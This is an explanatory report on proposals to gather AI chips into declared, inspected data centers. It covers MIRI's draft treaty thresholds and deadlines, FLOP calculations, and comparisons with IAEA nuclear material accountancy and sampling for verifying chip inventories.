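# Consolidating AI Chips in Declared, Monitored Facilities

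## What does it mean to consolidate AI chips in declared facilities?

Consolidating AI chips means gathering the processors that train and run AI models into data centers that governments have declared to a verification body and that its inspectors may enter. Large data centers would be registered where they are, and smaller groups of chips would be moved into them. The idea comes from proposals for international limits on AI, under which states that distrust one another would need a way to check that nobody is secretly training a prohibited model. The obvious precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify how countries account for civilian nuclear material. No treaty requires countries to consolidate AI chips in this way.

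Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues that superintelligent AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They advocate a halt, but their definitions are also useful to people who don't.

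### Chips, clusters and scale

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processors or Google's TPUs. The unit of that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, people who write rules about them convert their capacity to a common measure, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

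Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by running data through the model and repeatedly adjusting those numbers. Inference runs the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question. A large training run connects thousands of chips with fast links because the chips must keep exchanging results. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier study of verification, most chips that run AI models can also train them. Somebody therefore has to check a government's claim that its chips only serve customers.

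A cluster is a group of chips that work together, and it matters more than any single chip. Scher and colleagues call any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents a covered chip cluster. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the limit is well above what hobbyists own and well below what AI companies use.

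An H100 that trains with 8-bit numbers and is kept busy half the time performs about 989 trillion operations a second, roughly its full speed on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At that rate they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft would put a training run under monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, above which the draft would ban it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep the same 16 chips working for eight years. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 in under three hours on the same assumptions, though these are generous for so large a cluster. A limit on training can therefore mostly leave small clusters alone, because their owners would have to wait too long to reach it.

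These figures will have to change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need fewer than two. This is why their draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which is far more contentious than counting hardware. Without such restrictions, a consolidation scheme would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually cover machines that ordinary people own.

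Chips appeal to verifiers because they are expensive (about $31,000 each at the price above), they are specialized, and a developer needs thousands of them for a frontier model. Few firms make them, so a verifier could start from the records of a few sellers. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC holds around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers because many data centers train no AI.

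### Declaring, inspecting, moving

A declaration is a report of what a party has and where it is. For chips, it gives the address, the type, the number and, where possible, the serial numbers. Arms control has long used declarations. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, gave one another inventories of their capital ships with the tonnage of each. A declaration alone shows only what a party chose to report, so inspectors would also need to visit the site, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. MIRI judges that states could begin such inspections almost at once with existing technology, given an agreement that lets inspectors in. Counting the chips does not show what they are computing, which requires separate methods called chip-use verification.

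Consolidation also requires every cluster above the threshold to be in a declared site. The owner of a large data center mostly has to handle paperwork and inspections, but a university or small company with, say, 40 H100s in a basement may have to ship the machines to someone else's building and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not consider this onerous because cloud customers already work that way.

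The requirement to move chips is aimed mainly at small clusters, and this is where the scheme is weakest, because a verifier would have the most trouble finding those clusters if their owners didn't declare them. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, since they draw a lot of power and the press reports on many of them. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find too, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. National authorities could use sales records, mandatory reporting and police powers to find small clusters, but this assumes that the government wants to find them.

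Breakout is when a party decides to break the rules and tries to get the forbidden result before anyone can stop it. The time between the decision and the result is the breakout time. Consolidation should help others notice a breakout sooner, since inspectors would be on site, and those responding would know which facilities to act against. But the chips would still be in buildings with the power and cooling to run them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this leaves too little time to respond. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still propose keeping the chips because they want people to go on using existing AI.

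### Four questions in one word

Supporters and critics of these schemes both talk about "concentrating" computing power, but the word conflates four questions: where the chips are, who owns them, who may use them, and who can stop them. Computing power can be concentrated in one of these respects without being concentrated in the others.

Ordinary cloud computing already concentrates the location and ownership of chips while spreading their use widely. A small firm in Lyon may rent chips that stand in Virginia and belong to an American cloud company, in a building shared with thousands of other customers. The cloud company, its electricity supplier, and the authorities in Virginia and Washington can all stop the chips. Under the MIRI draft, small clusters would move to declared facilities, but their owners would keep title to them. Chips could be used only for permitted work, and foreign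 governments that cannot stop them today would gain the power to do so.

A recent American rule regulates the use of advanced chips but not their location. The rule, which the US Commerce Department put into force on 19 November 2026, covers chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that supply substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together, and an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer over several sites. If a data center starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator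 must obtain an American license at that point, according to the law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

A data center in Malaysia might, for example, have a Malaysian owner and a Chinese tenant. The chips don't move or change owners, yet the US government claims a say over who may log in. It can refuse a license and punish a violation afterwards, but only the operator or the Malaysian state can shut the machines down immediately.

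That example also shows why the four questions are not entirely separate. A government can send police to any data center in its territory, whatever the contracts say, so moving chips to another country also moves some of the power to stop them. Being able to stop a data center is also different from being able to direct its work. If five governments can each halt a data center but none can direct its work alone, control over the chips may be more dispersed than before, even though they are all in one building.

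### Easier to check, easier to capture

The case for consolidation is that a few known sites are easier to check. Inspectors are scarce, and a permanent team can watch one large hall far more closely than a traveling team can watch many small sites. Once every large cluster must be in a declared facility, an undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors do not need to work out what it was computing. Scher and colleagues also argue that current chips have such limited security features that the only feasible alternative to consolidation, for now, is to destroy the chips. In their view, remote monitoring fails if the verifier does not know where a chip is, because the owner could decline to install the monitoring software.

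The case that consolidation makes checking easier is stronger for declared chips than for the world's whole stock, because checking the whole stock also depends on what happens outside the declared sites. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centers gives would-be cheaters a reason to spread a training run across many small ones. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a government sabotages the process in its own territory, and they suggest using intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections to cover the gap.

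Critics answer that fewer sites under one authority are easier to capture. Someone who wanted to control a country's AI, such as a president, a general or an official of the inspectorate, would have only a few buildings to occupy, and would inherit a complete register of addresses and serial numbers and a legal system for refusing use of the chips. If the chips were scattered, that person would first have to find them. Scher and colleagues, who propose consolidation, concede much of this. They list centralizing AI infrastructure, along with monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, among the elements that a government could misuse for authoritarian ends.

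They reply by comparing consolidation with what they expect to happen without an agreement, which is that a private company, perhaps together with a government, builds superintelligence and between one and ten people control it. A supervised register looks mild by comparison. But the figure is a judgment, and they offer no measurement to support it. The comparison will also persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is near enough, and controllable enough, to give anyone such power. Readers who expect slower progress are comparing consolidation with something closer to today's cloud market, and may well reach the opposite conclusion.

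Both claims can be true. They rest on the same fact, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of their scheme, that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and disable. The argument for checking depends mainly on where the chips are, while the argument about capture depends much more on who may use the chips and who can stop them. A treaty could settle those last two questions very differently for the same buildings.

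### Where the politics stands in December 2026

Governments are not negotiating any of this. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to continue talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue after the administration's preferred term for AI. Analysts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal with incidents such as an autonomous program breaking into the other country's systems, and did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. Even handling such incidents would first require each government to make its own companies report serious ones. In mid-November, days before the two presidents met again, VOA (2026) reported that the notification mechanism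 was not yet operational.

The meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The most concrete result was an agreement between the two presidents, described afterwards by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep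 humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. Consolidating chips in declared facilities would consist almost entirely of monitoring compliance, so the agreement is still far from such a scheme.

Inside the United States, the main instrument is a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the parties set deadlines on 3 December for each company to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and a first review by a committee of its board by the end of January. These measures cover how companies supervise their models, not where they keep their chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of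 their trade truce still unsettled.

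## What would the published proposals require of chip owners and governments?

No government has proposed a text for consolidating AI chips, so the details of what it would require come from researchers' proposals. The most precise is Article V of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It places duties on states, and each state would have to pass laws that bind the companies, universities and individuals in its territory. The United States did something similar for its chemical industry after it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, with an implementing act in 1998 and regulations from the Commerce Department.

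The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with almost the same article. The two versions differ on who inspects the chips, which would matter to owners. The website's version gives the job to a new international agency, whereas the November draft has member governments do the monitoring and an agency coordinate them, so an American company could expect visits from Chinese inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* says that its writers are not policymakers and that many of its numbers are best guesses. Article V's limits and deadlines deserve the same caution.

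### What counts as a cluster

Article V applies to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues define a cluster broadly enough that owners would find the threshold hard to avoid. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on one job. A company with an eight-H100 server in each of three cities would have one covered cluster of 24 chips if it trained a model on all three at once. If the servers did unrelated work and had only ordinary internet connections, they would count as three small clusters, which are exempt from most of Article V.

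A cluster also falls under Article V if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s, however slow the chips are. Scher and colleagues included this limit to stop people from spreading a banned training run across many small sites. Some single servers exceed the limit, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips.

Breaking up a cluster to escape the rule would violate it. For example, a laboratory with 40 H100s could not give 13 or 14 of them to each of three departments a week before the deadline.

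Owners may keep chips below the threshold where they are without registering them, but may not link them into larger clusters, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembles a cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip below the threshold but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have listed all the clusters.

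### The first 120 days

Each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find and list every covered cluster in its territory and get it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, it would send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and the connections between them. Training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so the connections give inspectors some idea of what a cluster can do. The government would then send an updated register at least every 90 days.

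Besides using mandatory reports and sales records to find the clusters, a government could interview the technicians who build data centers and run sting operations against black-market dealers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might encourage cooperation by buying chips outright or offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into a declared facility. The US government might also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation, though Article V does not require any change of ownership.

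Governments would closely monitor each other's consolidation of chips, since each would suspect the others of holding some back. Foreign inspectors could accompany local authorities on searches and transfers, and would have access to transport hubs and shipping records.

Large data centers would stay in place and remain privately owned. Their owners would have to admit inspectors, install tamper-evident equipment, prevent anyone from removing chips, and, under a separate article, accept continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to convert under these terms. Chips in clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to a manageable number of secure facilities. A data center with 5,000 H100-equivalents falls between these groups and would presumably stay in place if its owner could secure it.

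However, even the chips at a large site must move elsewhere if the owner cannot secure the site well enough. The Coalition Technical Body can also require a government to gather its chips into fewer facilities. This is the most open-ended duty in Article V because the draft sets no minimum number of sites below which the body must stop consolidating, which leaves a company that has spent billions on a new data center without a firm assurance that its chips can stay there.

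Inspectors must also be able to get to the site. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that a team should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. That would mainly affect data centers built next to a remote dam or gas field. Governments would also aim to keep AI chips apart from other computers to make it easier to check what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues admit that separation is not strictly necessary. The two kinds of hardware often share a building today, and separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

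Four months is very little time for all of this. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centers within days or weeks, but they expect moving the chips to take longer because someone may first have to build space for them. A government that found all its small clusters in the second month could still miss the deadline if it lacked the floor space, power and cooling for the chips.

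### Moving and scrapping chips

After that, a government would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, within the country or abroad, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to approve it before the chips left. Inspectors could observe the transfer, and the agency could demand custody records showing who held the chips at each step. Sales and transfers among member states would start from a presumption of approval. In an emergency the chips could move first, and the agency would check afterwards that the transfer took place as reported.

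The clause on transfers sets no minimum number of chips. Applied literally, it would make a company wait two weeks to return one faulty H100 to the manufacturer. Large data centers replace chips all the time, so negotiators would probably want a standing permission for repairs or a threshold below which no notice is needed. Either change would give a cheater a way to remove small numbers of chips, so inspectors would have to keep a running count of the chips that left under it.

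A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction. The owner could not throw it away, and could not salvage or resell its parts without authorization. Otherwise an owner could write off chips as defective, repair them and use them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them in. They also note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so supervised destruction would be a routine and permanent part of the system.

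### Why sixteen?

At first sight, a threshold of 16 H100s looks far too low. When the draft appeared, the largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s working with 16-bit numbers at half their full speed perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second, so they would need about 1,980 years for a run of that size. Models trained at that scale had not caused a catastrophe, so inspecting such a small group of chips seems unnecessary. A threshold of 64 chips would keep such a run out of reach for about 50 years, even with algorithms ten times as efficient.

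Some of this disagreement is about numerical precision. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which cuts the 1,980 years to about 990. But most of it is about which training runs the agreement is supposed to prevent. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the run in the objection is 500 times larger. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, and 64 would reach it in six months, which is short enough that someone might be tempted to try.

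The relationship is easy to write down. If *C* is the size of the smallest forbidden run in FLOP, *r* is the speed of one chip, and *T* is the longest time that a violator could keep going without being noticed, then the smallest cluster that a verifier has to worry about is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *T*).

If *r* is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the speed of an H100 on the assumptions above, and *T* is two years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP gives 16 chips. A limit of 10^26 gives about 1,600, and a limit of 5 × 10^26 gives about 8,000. Anyone who thinks 16 is too low therefore has to argue either that larger training runs are safe or that a violator could not keep a run secret for close to two years.

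MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Ideally the limit would apply to what a model can do, but nobody can know that until the model exists, and by then it may be too late. A government can, however, estimate the amount of computation before a run starts. Because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, MIRI concludes that the limit should be well below the amount used to train the largest models of 2025. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, during which better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive. MIRI acknowledges that the limit is still a gamble, since it assumes that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement begins.

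Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for a threshold of 16 chips. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about a million dollars, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It hopes that a run lasting two years would be unusual enough for someone to notice. The rule would mainly burden people who obey it, such as a university that has to ship its 40 chips to another building and fill in forms, because a secret program of the same size would have a fair chance of going unnoticed.

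Others worry that even 16 chips might be too many. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* notes that 16 is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight. In a comment on MIRI's post explaining its thresholds, one reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. A single H100 could do that much computation in about 27 hours. The reader concluded that enforcing such a limit would be hopeless and that a plan should not depend on it. If the reader is right about the computation, no version of Article V would work, because the dangerous clusters would be far too small for anyone to find.

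### Starting with the largest sites

Governments could also phase in clusters by size, starting with the largest. In one version that Scher and colleagues describe, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to join the system within the first 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. A few large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, so most of the stock would come under monitoring early, and intelligence services would have more time to prepare for the difficult search for small clusters.

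However, a government could use the extra time to cheat. If it knew that inspectors would not look for clusters of 5,000 chips until the second month, it could spend the first month moving chips into secret sites. Scher and colleagues accept that this risk may be necessary to get started. They point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect.

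An appendix to the draft has a more detailed timetable. For each cluster size, it gives the date by which authorities should have found and begun monitoring such clusters, and how long one would take to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
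| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines closely match the computing times. A cluster of exactly 1,000 H100s that started a banned run on the first day would come under monitoring shortly before it finished. The match is much worse for clusters just below a cutoff. A cluster of 900 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. Owners would have to report all covered clusters on day 1, which would shorten that delay if they were honest but do little about a government hiding its own cluster.

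The appendix's timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster. The appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, so a government that followed it could be in breach of the article for about 20 months. The appendix seems more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 H100-equivalents to be hard to find. A treaty would need to adopt the appendix's dates or accept that most members will miss the 120-day deadline.

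### Proposals that rely on registration

Other proposals would require less of small owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks a basic version could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In a second phase, a chain of custody would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would make random checks. Later phases would add security features to the chips and cut off sales to countries that refuse international monitoring.

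None of these measures would require anyone to move chips. A university with 40 H100s would appear in the registry and might eventually be audited, but it could keep the chips on campus. Belfield discusses consolidation in a separate proposal, under which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together in highly secure facilities. The rest of the world's chips would stay where they are.

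Belfield can be less strict about small clusters because he is concerned with much larger training runs. He takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. By the formula above, a violator would need about 1,600 H100s to reach it in two years. He would confine inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. He also thinks the monitoring agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. These countries would have less reason to suspect one another of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues face a harder problem because their agreement has to assure Washington and Beijing of each other's compliance, and they argue that voluntary declarations could never do that.

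Some recent work by American, European and Chinese researchers is at a much earlier stage than a treaty article with a 120-day deadline. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, is about how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into specific claims that each could check. It treats verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure as complementary. Shih and colleagues intend the paper to support dialogue, and say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

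Plan A, published in July 2026, comes closer to consolidation. The AI Futures Project describes it in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the plan rather than predicting it. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the plan's requirements. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centers that house the chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Eventually the chips would run cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

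These rules cover registration, inspection and security, but in practice they might bring most chips into declared facilities. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), Plan A would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". The summary also mentions verification technology that would take one to two years to develop, whereas Article V would begin with inspectors, cameras and paperwork.

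If the figure of 98.5 percent is right, the plan would tolerate 150,000 H100-equivalents outside the system for every ten million in the world. If one government gathered them in one place and ran them as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier examples, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. If they were scattered in groups of 16, each group would need two years. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not just on their share of the total. On that view, a fixed percentage becomes less reassuring as the total number of chips grows, and a verifier would also need to know how many of the missing chips were together.

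## Can chips be counted the way nuclear material is counted?

A register of chips is of little use unless someone notices when listed chips go missing. The IAEA has worked on the same problem with uranium and plutonium for decades. Its stock-taking method, called material accountancy, suits chips fairly well because they are separate objects with serial numbers. However, it is difficult to get a complete list to start from.

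### How the IAEA keeps its books

A country that accepts full safeguards first gives the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material. Its facilities then keep accounts, much like a warehouse, and record every receipt, shipment and loss. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory, which inspectors verify. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives the equation that compares the books with the inventory:

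MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*.

*PB* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *X* is everything added, *Y* is everything removed and *PE* is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the difference between the stock that should be there according to the books and the stock people found.

Some nuclear facilities handle only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. The IAEA expects these facilities to have zero material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the recorded and physical inventories. Any other result points to a problem that inspectors should investigate, even if it is only a bookkeeping mistake. Other facilities handle powders, gases and solutions in bulk. Their operators have to weigh and sample the material, and because every measurement has some error, the IAEA expects the two inventories to differ slightly.

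A small measurement error can amount to a lot of plutonium. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent when the operator balances its plutonium accounts. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant extracted 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year and balanced its accounts once, one standard deviation would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

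Inspectors also have to detect a loss in time to respond. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in used fuel. It uses such estimates to decide how often to inspect. Its goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July.

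Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to count. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what people moved in the meantime. For example, a reactor may run for more than a year between refuelings. If its core has stayed under seal, inspectors don't need to recheck the fuel until the operator next opens the core.

The IAEA's safeguards system is small compared with the AI industry. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000, operated almost 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports, or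 between four and five days per verification.

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million of the agency's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. The verification money would buy roughly 6,000 H100s at mid-2025 prices. The chips in a single data center with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, so an inspectorate as large as the IAEA's would add little to the cost of the industry it monitored.

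Governments might still fail to pay for counting chips. Member states held the IAEA's 2026 budget at the previous year's level, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high. The EU complained in 2026 that €124.2 million in contributions was unpaid, nearly a third of what member states owed for 2025.

### A balance for chips

Suppose that a data center begins the year with 100,000 H100s. It receives 8,000 more and sends 2,500 broken ones to be destroyed under supervision. (The numbers are an illustration and don't describe a real site.) The books should show

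100,000 + 8,000 − 2,500 = 105,500 chips.

At the end of the year, inspectors count 105,460 chips, so 40 are missing. That is less than 0.04 percent of the stock, and at a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, inspectors could not distinguish a gap that small from measurement error. But chips are counted as individual items, so the gap should be zero. Forty H100s are enough for two clusters above the MIRI draft's limit of 16. The inspectors would want to know which 40 serial numbers are missing, who last handled those chips and whether they are simply at a repair shop.

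How quickly inspectors must discover a loss depends mostly on how many chips are missing, because a chip needs no chemical conversion before use, only power, cooling and a network. At the speed assumed for the MIRI draft's limits, an H100 would take about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run. Forty H100s would take 292 days, so if they disappeared the day after an annual count, they could finish a forbidden run more than two months before the next one. A count every 90 days would catch any group of up to 130 chips in time, but to catch a group of 1,000, inspectors would have to count every 11 days or watch the exits continuously.

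A small unexplained loss at one site may also be part of a larger one. If 25 data centers each lost 40 chips, somebody could assemble a cluster of 1,000 and finish the run in under 12 days. Inspectors who tolerated such losses at each site would miss this. To detect it, they would have to add up the losses across a whole country, and probably across borders too, since chips are easy to ship.

A balance of zero would not prove that all the chips are where they should be, either. One trick the IAEA expects from a cheating operator is overstating what has left the facility, for example by recording more waste than there was. The operator in the example could destroy 2,500 chips, claim to have destroyed 2,540, and sell the other 40. The books and the inspectors' count would then both show 105,460 chips, so MUF would be zero. To prevent this, the MIRI draft requires somebody to certify the destruction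 of broken chips.

### Checking a sample

Counting 100,000 chips one by one takes a long time, so inspectors would often check a random sample. They would pick serial numbers from the operator's list and ask to see those chips. If 1,000 chips were missing, each check would have a 1 percent chance of finding a missing one, and about 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

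Small losses are far harder to find this way. If *N* is the number of chips on the list, *d* is the number missing and *β* is the acceptable chance of finding nothing wrong, the number of checks is approximately

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*)).

If 17 chips were missing, just enough for a cluster above the MIRI draft's limit, the inspectors would need to check about 16,000 chips. The table shows, again as an illustration, the number of checks needed for several sizes of loss and how long the missing chips would take to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

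| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 12 days |
| 100 | 3,000 | 117 days |
| 40 | 7,200 | 292 days |
| 17 | 16,000 | 1.9 years |

The two difficulties partly offset each other. Inspectors could detect a large theft with a few hundred checks, but they would need to repeat them very often because the thief could soon make use of the chips. Detecting a small theft takes thousands of checks, but inspectors could spread them over many visits because the thief would need a year or two to make use of the chips. But they would have to ensure that nobody put the chips back or borrowed others to fill the gap.

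Inspectors could also accept a lower chance of detecting a missing or fake item. The IAEA gives 50 percent as an example for inspections of fresh fuel, and at that level the 16,000 chip checks would fall to about 4,000. Those odds might deter a company that would be ruined if it were caught, but a government that expected little punishment might take the risk.

Seals would help more than a larger sample. If the chips sat in sealed cabinets of 72, the inspectors would have about 1,400 seals to check instead of 100,000 chips. But technicians need to open the cabinets for repairs. In the example above, 2,500 chips a year broke down beyond repair, about seven a day, and each replacement would break a seal. The data center would need inspectors on site to reseal the cabinets, or cameras that recorded every repair. A reactor core is much easier to keep sealed because nobody opens it for months.

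### Where chips are easier, and where they are harder

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they don't evaporate, stick to the inside of pipes or turn into other elements. Two honest people who count the chips in the same hall should get the same number, whereas two measurements of a tank of plutonium solution may differ. Serial numbers also make it harder to hide missing chips during an inspection by borrowing others from another facility, which the IAEA warns a country might do with nuclear material. One kilogram of uranium oxide looks much like another, but a borrowed chip would have the wrong serial number unless somebody had changed it.

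Resale complicates the accounting, but an IAEA procedure for nuclear material would carry over. The agency matches each reported shipment with a reported receipt and asks governments about any that don't match. If a company in Texas reported selling 500 chips to a buyer in Dubai, the authorities in Dubai should report 500 arrivals with the same serial numbers. The procedure would fail if the buyer were outside the system, or were a shell company that passed the chips on to someone else.

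Substitution may be a worse problem for chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors can identify plutonium by the neutrons, gamma rays and heat it gives off, and a thief who left a dummy fuel assembly in its place would have to imitate these. A chip gives off nothing so distinctive. A cheating operator might put an old processor under the right cooling plate with the right label, and inspectors could not tell from the outside. They would have to test the chip, perhaps by running a calculation on it that only a genuine H100 could finish in the time allowed, with its connections to other machines unplugged so that they could not contribute.

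Repairs make it harder to decide what inspectors should count. A server contains several boards, each of which may hold more than one processor, and a repair shop can move parts between them. If the register listed only servers, an owner could remove two processors and the server's serial number would still match the register. Listing every processor would require technicians to report thousands of small changes a year, and many of the apparently missing chips would be paperwork errors. Inspectors chasing these errors could easily overlook a real theft.

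### How many chips are there?

All of these methods start from a list, but no list of the world's AI chips exists, so researchers have to estimate the total from sales. Early in 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based partly on companies' financial reports and disclosures, and found that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued through 2026, the total would reach around 50 million by the end of the year. An estimate from sales may also include chips that have since failed.

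Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, in violation of US export controls. Their middle estimate was 140,000. They had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports.

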